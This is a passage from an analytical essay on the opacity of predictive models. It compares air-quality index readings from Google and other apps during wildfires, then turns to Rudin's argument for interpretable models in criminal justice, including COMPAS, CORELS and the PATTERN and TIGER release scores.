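Each pollutant has its own AQI, and the highest becomes the reading for the place. This rule is cautious, but it works only if the station measures the pollutant that matters. Google gives the example of a station that measures only ozone and would report good air during a dust storm. A station without a particle monitor could do the same in thick smoke.

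### One hour of smoke and three readings

Published formulas can also give very different answers. Suppose the air contains 10 µg/m³ of PM2.5 for 23 hours, and then smoke raises it to 150 for an hour. The official daily AQI uses the 24-hour average, which is (23 × 10 + 150) ÷ 24, or 15.8 µg/m³.

The EPA's public website, AirNow, uses a faster method called NowCast for current conditions. It covers the past 12 hours and gives recent hours more weight when the air is changing:

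**NowCast = (c₁ + w·c₂ + w²·c₃ + … + w¹¹·c₁₂) ÷ (1 + w + w² + … + w¹¹)**

Here c₁ is the concentration in the latest hour, c₂ is that in the hour before, and so on. The weight w is the lowest of the twelve concentrations divided by the highest, with a minimum of 0.5. In steady air w is close to 1, and NowCast is almost an ordinary 12-hour average. In the example, 10 ÷ 150 is below the minimum, so w is 0.5 and each hour counts half as much as the one after it. The latest hour gets about half the total weight, so the result is roughly (150 + 10) ÷ 2, or 80.

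The website of a cheap sensor might show the latest hour alone, or even the latest ten minutes.

| Method | PM2.5 (µg/m³) | AQI | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour average | 15.8 | 63 | Moderate |
| NowCast | 80 | 168 | Unhealthy |
| Latest hour | 150 | 225 | Very unhealthy |

If the smoke stays at 150, NowCast reaches 115 after the second hour and about 132 after the third, when it first enters the "very unhealthy" category. The 24-hour average is still 27.5, or "moderate". If the smoke instead clears after one hour, NowCast is still 45, or "unhealthy for sensitive groups", an hour later, although the air has returned to its original level.

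All three figures are correct. The 24-hour average describes a day's exposure, while the latest hour is more useful to someone about to go outside. The figures are confusing when presented only as "63" or "225", because the reader does not know what period each number covers.

Official air-quality figures can mislead people even when no secret model is involved, for example by averaging readings over long periods. In *Bay Area wildfires expose weaknesses of air quality warning system*, McKinnon (2017) argued that the index failed to give the public the information it needed when smoke from the wine-country fires reached San Francisco in October 2017.

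Air-quality sites can use different scales as well as different averaging periods. During the smoke of September 2020, a writer for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2020) looked up the small Californian town of McKinleyville and found values that differed by more than 150, with one site rating the air very hazardous and another rating it fine. One of the maps used a reversed scale, on which 100 meant ideal air and zero meant bad air.

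### What Google showed in Sacramento

Rudin and Carlson write, in two sentences, that during the 2018 California wildfires Google replaced the EPA's index with a proprietary black box model from an outside company, and that the model rated pollution levels safe while people were reporting a layer of ash on their cars. They do not give Google's reading, the time, or an official measurement for comparison. The headline of the *Sacramento Bee* report that Rudin cites, by Michael McGough, was more cautious: Google's results "appear at odds with reality, some say".

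The outside company was BreezoMeter, an Israeli firm that supplied Google's air-quality results. Five months earlier, it had described those results differently. Google had just added air-quality cards to its search page, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Air Quality & Pollution Widget Smells Off?* (2018) questioned a Beijing reading that fell from 187 to 42 in about 20 hours. BreezoMeter replied that stronger wind had dispersed the pollution, so a reading that looked like a mistake could have been right. It also said that the cards showed "only the latest data from the nearest governmental monitoring station" to the city centre, and contrasted this with a fuller picture that would add traffic, local weather and dispersion models.

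These accounts cannot both describe the same card at the same time. Google may have switched from station readings to BreezoMeter's model between March and August, or Rudin and Carlson may have assumed that a reading credited to BreezoMeter came from its model. Google's current help page does not resolve the conflict, because it describes both methods and says that several Google products still show a single station's reading.

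If the card showed a government measurement, no opaque model produced the number. The measurement might have been hours old, or the station might have been too far away or lacked a particle monitor. Google could have exposed any of these problems by printing the station's name, the time and the pollutants it measured. If the number came from BreezoMeter's model, secrecy explains much better why nobody outside could find the fault. The model might have missed the smoke or given too much weight to a distant station, and only the company could have checked.

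Even on BreezoMeter's account, the card credited the company for a government measurement, so users could not easily tell a station reading from a model's estimate.

The word "replaced" is doubtful in either case. Google's cards were new in March, and the official index was still available elsewhere, though the cards may have been easier to find. The Sacramento Metropolitan Air Quality Management District's *Wildfire Smoke Information* (2018), last updated on 20 August, directed residents to a site with current PM2.5 and ozone readings and told anyone who saw or smelled smoke to stay indoors.

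The ash is weak evidence that the reading was wrong. In Axios' *What the air quality index misses* (2025), Niloufar Nazmi, who manages an air and radiation division at the EPA, explains that a place downwind of a fire can get a lot of ash without any effect on the AQI. The index counts fine particles in the air, not ash that has settled on cars, so a low reading can be correct on a street covered in ash. The district's advice shows that smoke was a real problem in Sacramento that month, but not how much PM2.5 was in the air when someone checked Google.

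Rudin and Carlson claim only that the reading "easily could have led to unsafe situations". Neither they nor Rudin's preprint identifies anyone who became ill because of it, so the episode has no documented victim, unlike the cases of Edward French, who was killed, and Glenn Rodríguez, who spent extra months in prison. A victim would have been hard to identify, because someone who had an asthma attack would have to show that they had seen the reading and gone out because of it.

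Such errors can still cause harm. WHYY's *Some people rely on air quality forecasts for their health* describes Carolyn Moseley, a Philadelphia woman in her sixties with asthma. In the summer of 2023, smoky air and a virus together caused her airway to collapse, and she regained consciousness about two weeks later in intensive care. No wrong reading contributed to her illness, but she now checks the air quality every morning before deciding whether to go out, so a false "good" could put her in danger.

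### Los Angeles in January 2025

Google bought BreezoMeter in 2022. A personal blog post, *Air Quality Algorithms (Part I)* (2025), reports that Apple gets its air-quality figures from Google via BreezoMeter. It also describes repeatedly getting quite different numbers from Apple and the website Weather Underground as Canadian smoke crossed the continent that June. If Apple does get its figures this way, an iPhone and an Android phone that show the same reading may be using one source, so their agreement is poor evidence that the reading is correct.

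The fires around Los Angeles in January 2025 also produced puzzling readings. PM2.5 reached unhealthy to hazardous levels at the worst times. But LAist, a local news site, reported that the official AQI was between 30 and 60 across the county one Monday evening, while firefighters were still working on huge fires in Pacific Palisades and Altadena.

People also asked PurpleAir, which sells cheap sensors and maps their readings, why its map was green. The company replied in *Wildfires in LA* that its sensors and the federal monitors had shown similar readings throughout the fires. PurpleAir has an interest in defending its product, but anyone could check the claim on the EPA's fire and smoke map, which shows both. Because two separate kinds of instrument agreed, a hidden flaw in one company's model is unlikely to explain the low numbers.

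The AQI measures how much particulate matter the air contains, not how poisonous the particles are. The fires had burned cars, buildings and plastics as well as trees, and *How scientists rushed to make L.A.'s actual air quality available* (Toussaint, 2025) lists lead, chlorine and bromine among the toxins in the air. A reading of 40 could therefore be accurate for PM2.5 and still be a bad guide to whether someone should sweep ash out of a house in Altadena.

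The index was still somewhat useful. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Frequently Asked Questions about Wildfire Smoke, Ash & Air Quality*, some toxins, including lead, travel by sticking to particles, so avoiding PM2.5 also reduces exposure to them. The board adds that toxin measurements take days or weeks to report, while particle readings take minutes or hours. A better phone app therefore could not have shown live toxin levels.

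In February nearly a dozen Californian lawmakers asked the EPA to set up a task force on monitoring the air and informing the public. They described residents as "confused by conflicting reports", according to Scientific American's *Urban Wildfire Smoke Sensors Miss Some Harmful Chemicals*. Full disclosure of every model would not have cleared up much of that confusion, because the AQI's list of pollutants is already public. Many residents wanted to know whether the air was safe, but the AQI covers only the pollutants on its list.

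### False alarms in Chicago, New York and New Hampshire

In April 2025, weather apps in Chicago made the opposite error, showing alarming levels of pollution when the air was fine, as a state climatologist explained on City Cast Chicago's *Does Air Quality in Chicago Really Get That Hazardous?!* (2025). Air Oasis (2025), which sells air purifiers and so benefits from worry about air quality, reports that apps showed an AQI between 300 and 400 while government services showed good air. Google blamed "a third party monitoring station inaccurately reporting high measurements".

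By Google's explanation, this was an input error, but Google also says that its model removes irregular values and compares sources with one another. Such a check should catch a station that reports hazardous air in a city where the official monitors report good air. If Google's model produced the Chicago readings, either the check failed or the model gave the bad station too much weight, and both would be faults in the model. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because Google publishes neither the weights nor the rule for rejecting a reading.

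Google's help page gives conflicting accounts of which sensors its model uses. It says in one place that the model incorporates commercial sensors and removes their invalid measurements, and a little further down that the commercial sensor network "isn't included in our model". The page may combine old and new text, but a Chicagoan could not tell from it whether a neighbour's sensor could trigger an alarm.

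People discovered the Chicago error by comparing the apps with the government's readings. An outside bank exposed the coding error at Moody's in the same way, but this method works only if someone has an independent number. Conspicuous errors are also easier to catch, and ozone is invisible, so nobody can tell by looking outside that a reading is too low. Caltech Magazine's *How Caltech's Real-Time Air Quality Monitor Unraveled Multiple Mysteries* describes a phone app that displayed a relatively low number while the university's monitor warned against going outside. The researchers noticed the discrepancy because they had their own instrument, and they looked to ozone to explain it.

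Missing official data can also cause false readings. One weekend in January 2025, phones in central and northern New York showed very high pollution, and people wondered whether smoke had arrived from California. Flack Broadcasting's *What's with the air quality readings throughout Central and Northern New York?* (2025) reported that officials blamed an iPhone glitch. Lite 98.7, a local radio station, explained that the apps had stopped receiving updates from the state's environmental department and were using outdated or wrong data. Displaying "no current reading" would have been more accurate and less alarming.

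Official monitors also fail. On 26 and 27 April 2025, a broken ozone monitor in Lincoln, Nebraska, produced falsely high AQI values. By Monday 28 April, the Lincoln-Lancaster County Health Department (2025) had announced the fault, named the pollutant and explained that the weather had not been right for so much ozone. An error code on the monitor had alerted the department's staff. The department's account was much fuller than Google's remark about an unnamed station in Chicago.

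Correcting a faulty reading does little good if apps do not pick up the correction. In NHPR's *A listener saw a worrisome weather alert on her phone* (2026), Kathleen Simmons of New Hampshire's environmental department recalls a phone that showed "apocalyptic" levels of carbon monoxide after a state monitor in Peterborough malfunctioned. Her team had already flagged the error and removed the data, but the app had not picked up the change.

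During a snowstorm in January 2026, Ingrid, a listener in Newmarket, got a similar alert about dangerous carbon monoxide and wondered whether everyone's furnaces were to blame. Simmons checked the nearest state monitor, about 25 miles away in Londonderry. Its highest hourly reading on 26 January was 0.4 parts per million, compared with the EPA's danger level of 35. A monitor that far away cannot rule out a local problem, but furnace exhaust disperses quickly outdoors. The most likely explanations are a badly placed cheap sensor or a faulty state reading that the app collected before anyone removed it. The app did not show where its number came from, so the state's forecaster could only guess at the cause.

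### Who owes the user an accurate reading

Several parties can handle a false reading before it reaches a phone: the sensor's owner, the agency or company that collects the data, the model's developer, and the app's maker. Each can reasonably say that another was better placed to catch the mistake. The user usually hasn't paid any of them for the reading and may not know that most of them exist.

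Few phone users can assess an air-quality model, so they are in much the same position as the Australian councils that won their lawsuit over S&P's rating. But S&P had rated a particular investment for sale to investors, and the councils could prove how much they had lost. An air-quality estimate is information, like the PSA, so a product-liability claim would probably face the objection that defeated the Rodgers family's claim. A negligence claim would still require proof that the reading caused the user's illness.

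Legal liability is also a crude way to decide who should check the numbers. In July 2026, smoke from Canadian fires brought hazardous air to several American cities, according to NASA's *A Week of Smoky Skies Across North America* (2026). The AQI in Milwaukee passed 600 on 16 July. Within about a week, a resident named Ryan Thompson had built SmokeDar, a free app that combined four sources of data, and a couple of thousand people were using it, he told WUWM in *Milwaukee man creates app to track air quality following wildfire smoke*. A strict duty to guarantee every number might stop people like Thompson from offering such apps, and he has no practical way to inspect the monitors that supply his data.

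Google chooses the sources, runs the model and decides when to reject a reading, so it can prevent errors that an app's users cannot trace. It is reasonable to expect Google to show the source and time of each reading, pass on corrections promptly, and name the station behind a false alarm. Thompson could also show the source and time if his suppliers gave him that information.

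## The argument of 2018 and 2019 that interpretable models should replace black boxes

Rudin used the Sacramento air readings, among other failures, to argue that no organisation should use a black box model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well. She argues that errors are harder to find in a black box and that post-hoc explanations can misdescribe what it does. She also thinks that an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists, at least for data in tables, and that companies profit from secret models without bearing the consequences of wrong predictions. In 2019 Rudin and Carlson went slightly further, writing that nobody should use black boxes for such decisions unless "absolutely necessary", and they doubted that it ever is.

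### Hidden errors, wrong reasons and vendors' profits

Rudin gives a medical example of a hidden error. Zech and colleagues found that their neural network for detecting pneumonia was responding to the word "portable" on x-ray images, which describes the machine and not the patient's lungs. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word could help predict illness in one hospital but mislead in another with different equipment. High accuracy on familiar images would not reveal the problem. Rudin thinks the flaw would certainly have been noticed in an interpretable model, or even in a black box with a post-hoc explanation. She thus concedes that such explanations can expose some model errors.

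Rudin's main objection to these explanations is that they can match a model's results while giving the wrong reasons. Her example is ProPublica's statistical model of COMPAS. Because race correlates with age and criminal record, a model that imitates COMPAS can use race even if COMPAS never does. A defendant might then be told that COMPAS predicts his arrest because he is black, although its formula does not include race. Rudin would rename such explanations "summaries of predictions".

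Other explanations are accurate but give too little information. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, the first explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the second why it might be a flute. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered the result for a rejected borrower, such as having $5,000 less debt. But another borrower might find it easier to get a better-paid job, and the lender does not know which change would be easiest for each applicant.

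Rudin's point about profit helps explain why courts might keep buying black boxes even if free models are equally good. A company cannot easily charge for a formula that fits on a card. She adds that competitors could work out a short secret formula from the results it produces, which gives the owner a reason to make it complicated.

These arguments would not be enough if interpretable models were much less accurate, because inaccurate models also harm people. Many researchers assume such a gap in accuracy. Rudin reproduces a graph from a US defence research agency in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain, and points out that the graph is not based on data and its axes have no units.

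In her own work, Rudin found little trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more when they could read a model, notice something odd, correct the data and try again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead, won a prize, and reported no difference in performance between the two approaches. Rudin chose and worked on these projects herself, so they show that the trade-off can be avoided in some cases, but not how often.

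### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Her theoretical argument starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* defines it by a limit on the loss, a measure of how badly a model fits the data:

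**Rashomon set = every model f for which loss(f) ≤ loss(f\*) + ε**

Here f\* is the best model available and ε is the extra loss we are willing to accept. If the best model gets 34% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 35% wrong.

The set of similarly accurate models tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). A new arrest depends partly on luck and on where the police are, and no form records either. Suppose a model is right about 65% of the time and we test it on 1,000 defendants. Chance can move the measured accuracy by about three percentage points in either direction, so the test cannot reliably distinguish between models that differ by a point or two.

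A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model because simple models can approximate complicated ones. For example, a complicated model might predict that the risk of arrest falls steadily with age, from 60% at 18 to 20% at 58. A table with four ten-year age bands, giving risks of 55%, 45%, 35% and 25%, is never more than five points away from it. If models that close together fit the data about equally well, the table is in the Rashomon set too.

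The general argument works the same way. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within some distance d. A Rashomon set that contains a complicated model and everything within d of it must then contain a simple model. If four such neighbourhoods fit inside the set without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves results of this kind under stated assumptions, so an analyst could know a simple model exists before searching for it.

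Noise also favours simplicity because a flexible model can memorise accidents in its data, a fault called overfitting. Rudin and Carlson give a formula that limits the damage:

**True error ≤ error on the data + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)**

N is the number of models that the algorithm could have chosen, n is the number of people in the data, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 5,000 people and δ at 5%, a choice among a million models gives a margin of about 4 percentage points. If the number of possible models is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, the margin is about 15 points. A model chosen from the larger set might still do well, but the guarantee is much weaker.

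Some problems may not have a large Rashomon set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests running several very different algorithms on the data as a rough test. If they perform similarly, the set is probably large. This means building some black boxes to find out whether one is necessary, a use Rudin accepts.

Models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals, so a defendant's result may depend on which model an official happened to adopt. Rudin sees having a choice of models as an advantage, since experts can pick the one they find easiest to understand. They could also look for one with a smaller racial gap in its errors. But a defendant could reasonably ask why the court did not use an equally accurate model that rated him low-risk, and the court could not justify its choice by accuracy.

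### A three-rule model for rearrest

A simple model may exist and still be hard to find. An algorithm called CORELS searches for short lists of rules, and looks for the list with the lowest value of this sum:

**Share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules**

The number λ sets the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take longer than anyone has, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them unexamined. On the data from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute:

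| Step | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 3 | Otherwise, more than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but meets the second, so the model predicts an arrest. If a clerk had recorded only one offence, the man would have met none of the first three rules and the model would have predicted no arrest. He or his lawyer can check this in a few seconds.

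The list's crudeness is also easy to see. When the man turns 24, the prediction changes to "no arrest", although his risk can hardly have changed overnight. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error in Broward County. But COMPAS sorts people into ten levels and the list into only two, so a judge learns less from the list. A points score like the PSA would be a fairer replacement.

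### How well people and simple models predict rearrest

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, the best-known test of COMPAS against simpler alternatives, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants. Each description gave seven facts, according to Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*: sex, age, the charge and its degree, and the numbers of adult offences, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

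Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) report in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the 400 participants were 62% accurate on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Inverse's *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism* gives the human accuracy as 67%. The lower figure probably averages individual answers, while the higher one probably comes from a majority vote among people who judged the same defendant. By either figure, untrained people were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product.

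Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. The inputs were age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). This result matters more for Rudin because her rule compares models with each other, not with people.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the test had been unusually easy for people. Participants saw only the most useful facts and learned after each answer whether they were right, feedback that judges rarely get. About half the defendants had been arrested again, so rearrest was not a rare outcome that people might misjudge. Lin and colleagues therefore varied all three conditions and collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. They also fitted a logistic regression to the same facts. The table shows the share of correct predictions for Broward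 County.

| Who or what predicted | Any new arrest (48% were arrested) | New arrest for violence (11% were arrested) |
|---|---|---|
| People, not told whether they were right | 62% | 60% |
| People, told after each answer | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |

The first column closely matches the original result. In the second, people did much worse because they expected too many arrests, even though the researchers had told them how rare arrests were. The 89% score is no better than what someone would get by predicting "no arrest" for every defendant.

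A ranking test avoids this problem. In data from a southwestern state, 9% of people returned to prison. Lin and colleagues gave participants fifteen facts about each person, including employment and drug use, then measured what share of those who returned were in the half that each method ranked as riskiest. A half picked at random would include 50% of them. The participants' riskiest half included 58%, compared with 74% for an established risk score called the LSI-R and 80% for the logistic regression.

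Lin and colleagues are right that untrained people do not generally match algorithms, but their results support Rudin on the choice between algorithms. Their regression equalled or beat the commercial scores in these comparisons, and anyone who has its weights can recalculate its scores. The regression ranked people better with fifteen facts than with five, so a court that insisted on only two inputs might needlessly give up some accuracy.

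Other research on reoffending is consistent with this. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review from 2022, found that logistic regression performed similarly to more complex methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees. The studies covered different crimes and populations, so the review's average accuracy of 81% means little by itself. In 2025 *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* selected the five algorithms that had performed best in earlier studies. These included a random forest, but also two generalized linear models and linear discriminant analysis, which rely on weighted sums. At least for predicting new crimes, nobody seems to have found a complex method that reliably outperforms the simple ones. The same may not be true for all tabular data, because some outcomes are much less noisy than a new arrest.

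### Tasks that gain from complexity

The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm objects that some tasks benefit from complex models and that human judgement is opaque too. Rudin partly accepts the first point, agreeing that neural networks have a large advantage with images, where the raw data are pixels that mean nothing individually.

Rudin replies that researchers can build networks whose reasoning people can follow. Chen, Li and colleagues developed one, called "This looks like that", to identify birds. During training it picks out typical parts of each species, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these examples, adds up the weighted similarities, and chooses the species with the highest total. Rudin says such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, though harder to train.

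This improves considerably on a saliency map, because the comparisons are part of the calculation. But a birdwatcher who can see which two heads the network compared still cannot recalculate the similarity it computed. Rudin allows for degrees of interpretability, and this network is much less interpretable than the seizure score, which a nurse can add up. Her rule applies only when performance is equal, so it would permit a hospital to use a black box that detected many more cancers than any interpretable system. Her disagreement with Holm is therefore mostly about how often such cases arise.

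The comparison with human judgement is less persuasive as a defence of black boxes in court, where a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. Those reasons may themselves be a kind of post-hoc explanation, but relying on a secret score makes the decision more opaque, because the judge cannot explain that part of it at all.

### An experiment in which openness made people worse at catching mistakes

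Rudin's argument assumes that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but everyone saw all eight.

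The two-fact formula was simple:

**Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000**

The formula overvalues bathrooms in small apartments. One test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. A sensible person would suspect that this was far too high.

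The first experiment had 1,250 participants, in four groups with different versions of the model and one group without a model. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. A difference that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

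The effect was statistically clear but small. Seeing the formula explained less than 1% of the variation in participants' answers, and the published analysis implies an average gap of roughly $37,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

The other two experiments help to explain this disadvantage. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-fact model, and half of them saw a warning beside unusual apartments. People who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to read, so they overlooked the odd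 combination of rooms.

The participants were members of the public paid a flat $1.00 to $2.50 to judge apartments, and a lawyer with a client's freedom at stake might look harder. The facts about the apartments were correct, so the experiments tested whether people notice a model's error, not a wrong entry on a form. Still, the experiments are good evidence against assuming that a published formula will make its users more alert. They also suggest an inexpensive remedy for courts, which is to ask officials for their own view before showing them the model's prediction, and to flag unusual cases.

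Seeing the formula helped the researchers themselves, who designed the trap around its large weight on bathrooms. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. An analyst who reads a formula in advance looks for cases where it would fail, while someone with one case to decide looks at that case and may treat the formula as a reason to trust the answer.

### Whether publishing a model makes anyone accountable

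Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. A published formula does not prove that an agency used it or entered the right facts, and an independent examiner can test a secret model by feeding it invented cases or comparing its past predictions with what happened.

Both points are right, but they are better suited to checking a whole system than a single decision. An examiner may find that a secret score works well on average even though one prisoner's score is based on a wrong answer. With an interpretable model, a prisoner who has his answers can check his score himself.

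Publishing a model can also help people game it. Rudin replies that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed. People should have to become better borrowers to improve their credit scores, for instance. Her reply is convincing for age and past convictions, which a defendant cannot change. It is less convincing for mortgage securities, because bankers who had the rating software could search for whatever risk it underestimated. Every model underestimates something, so calling such a model badly designed does not distinguish it from others.

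### Whether anyone should predict individuals' futures

A more radical criticism applies equally to COMPAS and the three-rule list. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents, found 47 real applications, and checked the eight most consequential against seven criticisms from earlier research.

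The first flaw Wang and colleagues list is the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it. A score may correctly predict that a defendant is likely to miss his hearing without showing whether he needs a text message, bus fare or a night in jail. This gap remains even if the model is perfectly interpretable or perfectly accurate. The Dane County trial gives the criticism some support, since its researchers suspected that cash bail rarely changed defendants' behavior.

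Rudin could answer that courts will keep making predictions with or without a model. A judge who detains someone as dangerous has made a forecast, and Lin and colleagues' work suggests that unaided forecasts of rare events can be very poor. However, their participants were not judges, and better forecasts do not justify every use of them. The criticism is strongest where an official can respond without a prediction, such as by sending every defendant a reminder, and weaker where the law requires a judgement about danger.

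### What each side expects about finding errors

These positions lead to different expectations about input errors and model errors.

| Position | Input errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | People find more of them, because there are fewer entries to check and the effect of each is visible | Experts who read the model find more of them, often before anyone uses it |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Users may overlook odd entries if the formula distracts them, unless something draws attention to the case | Users may catch fewer large mistakes, while analysts who study the formula can catch more |
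| Kroll and colleagues | Publishing the formula does little unless someone also checks the entries | Independent tests can find them without publication |
| Wang and colleagues | Correcting an entry does not justify a decision based on a prediction | Correcting the model leaves the gap between prediction and intervention |

The first two rows are compatible if different people do the checking. A fairly direct test would be to give defence lawyers real case files with mistakes deliberately added to the risk forms. Half the lawyers would also receive the points assigned to each answer, and half of each group would have to check every entry against the record before seeing the score. Comparing the groups would show whether seeing the formula or being required to check helps lawyers find more errors.

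## Published scores that decide eligibility for release by law, 2019 to 2026

Congress and the Louisiana legislature made a risk rating one of the legal conditions for early release. By contrast, New York's parole board could depart from a COMPAS score, and San Francisco's judges could reject the PSA's recommendation. A lawyer who finds a mistake on a risk form achieves little if nobody is allowed to act on it. The federal government publishes the points behind its score, PATTERN. Reporters and the developers of Louisiana's score, TIGER, have described the kinds of facts it uses, but not how much each one counts.

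### How PATTERN works

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a risk and needs assessment for federal prisons, and to review, test and publish it every year. The department named it the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, or PATTERN. Many federal prisoners can earn credits under the Act by taking part in programmes, and use them to move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Prisoners can generally use the credits only while PATTERN rates them minimum or low risk, although a warden can approve an exception.

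The current design, version 1.3, has 15 variables and four separate tools, according to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. Men and women each have one tool that predicts any new crime and another that predicts violent crime, and each tool has its own points. Some variables, such as criminal history, describe the past, while others, such as recent misconduct and completed programmes, can change during a sentence. Staff add up the points, and the total places the prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk.

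The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists the points for each answer and the range of totals for each risk level. A prisoner who has that document and his own record can recalculate his score. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) also provided worked examples of scoring for the previous version of the tool.

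PATTERN ranks people fairly well. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), a summary of the same review, reports an AUC between 0.75 and 0.79. The PSA's new-arrest scale had an AUC of 0.62 in San Francisco, though the two scores predict different outcomes for different groups of people.

A score can have a high AUC without being calibrated across groups. Where a cut-off has legal force, some black prisoners would lose early release if the score overstated their risk. The Act therefore requires the reviewers to test for racial and ethnic neutrality as well as accuracy. They must also test "dynamic validity", meaning whether changes in a prisoner's score during the sentence help predict his later conduct.

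### The errors in PATTERN and how reviewers found them

The Justice Department presented PATTERN in July 2019 and took public comments before prisons used it. Civil rights groups wrote to the department that September. According to the department, an independent review committee then recommended changes, and the developers adopted most of them. The revised tool, version 1.2, came into use in January 2020. Until then, publication had worked much as Rudin would hope, because outsiders could read the design and object to it.

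Two independent consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, found the errors in version 1.2 after the National Institute of Justice hired them in August 2020 for the yearly review. They examined the data, the supporting documents and the "syntax files", which contain the commands the developers had used for their statistical analysis, and found several discrepancies in scoring, coding and specification. In January 2021 they reported that some of the measures used to build the tool were wrong, and they worked with the Bureau of Prisons' research staff to correct them. The public report on the errors, which also introduced version 1.3, appeared that December.

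Readers of the published points would have struggled to find mistakes like these. Suppose the developers meant to count a prisoner's misconduct over the past year, but their code counted misconduct over his whole sentence. Staff would then apply points calculated from the whole sentence to misconduct from the past year. A prisoner who checked the sum would get the same wrong total as staff. To find this kind of error, a reviewer has to compare the points with the data and code that produced them.

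So the First Step Act's requirement for regular testing by people with access to the developers' files was at least as useful as its requirement for publication. But the process was slow. Version 1.2 had been in use for a year when the consultants reported the discrepancies, and for almost two years when the public could read about them. The National Institute of Justice has since published third and fourth reviews, both by the same consultants.

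### How TIGER became a condition for parole

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that the tool was meant to "treat criminal thinking". Prisons would identify the people most likely to return and give them the most counselling, therapy and job training.

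The state began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) credited TIGER with helping to shrink the prison population by almost a quarter since 2017. Laws passed in 2017 had also made more prisoners eligible for release, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to TIGER. But the tool certainly helped some people get out. Students at LSU's law clinic cited good scores when they argued for their clients' release.

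In early 2024 Louisiana Governor Jeff Landry called a special legislative session on crime, and lawmakers abolished parole for almost everyone who committed a crime after 1 August of that year. A separate law, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), changed the rules for people who were already in prison. Under the old rules, a panel of three could grant parole by a unanimous vote whatever the prisoner's risk rating, or by two votes to one if the prisoner met several conditions, including a low rating. The new law removed the majority vote and made the conditions, including the low rating, compulsory for everyone on the ordinary route.

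| | Before August 2024 | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed on a panel of three | Three, or two if the prisoner met extra conditions | Three |
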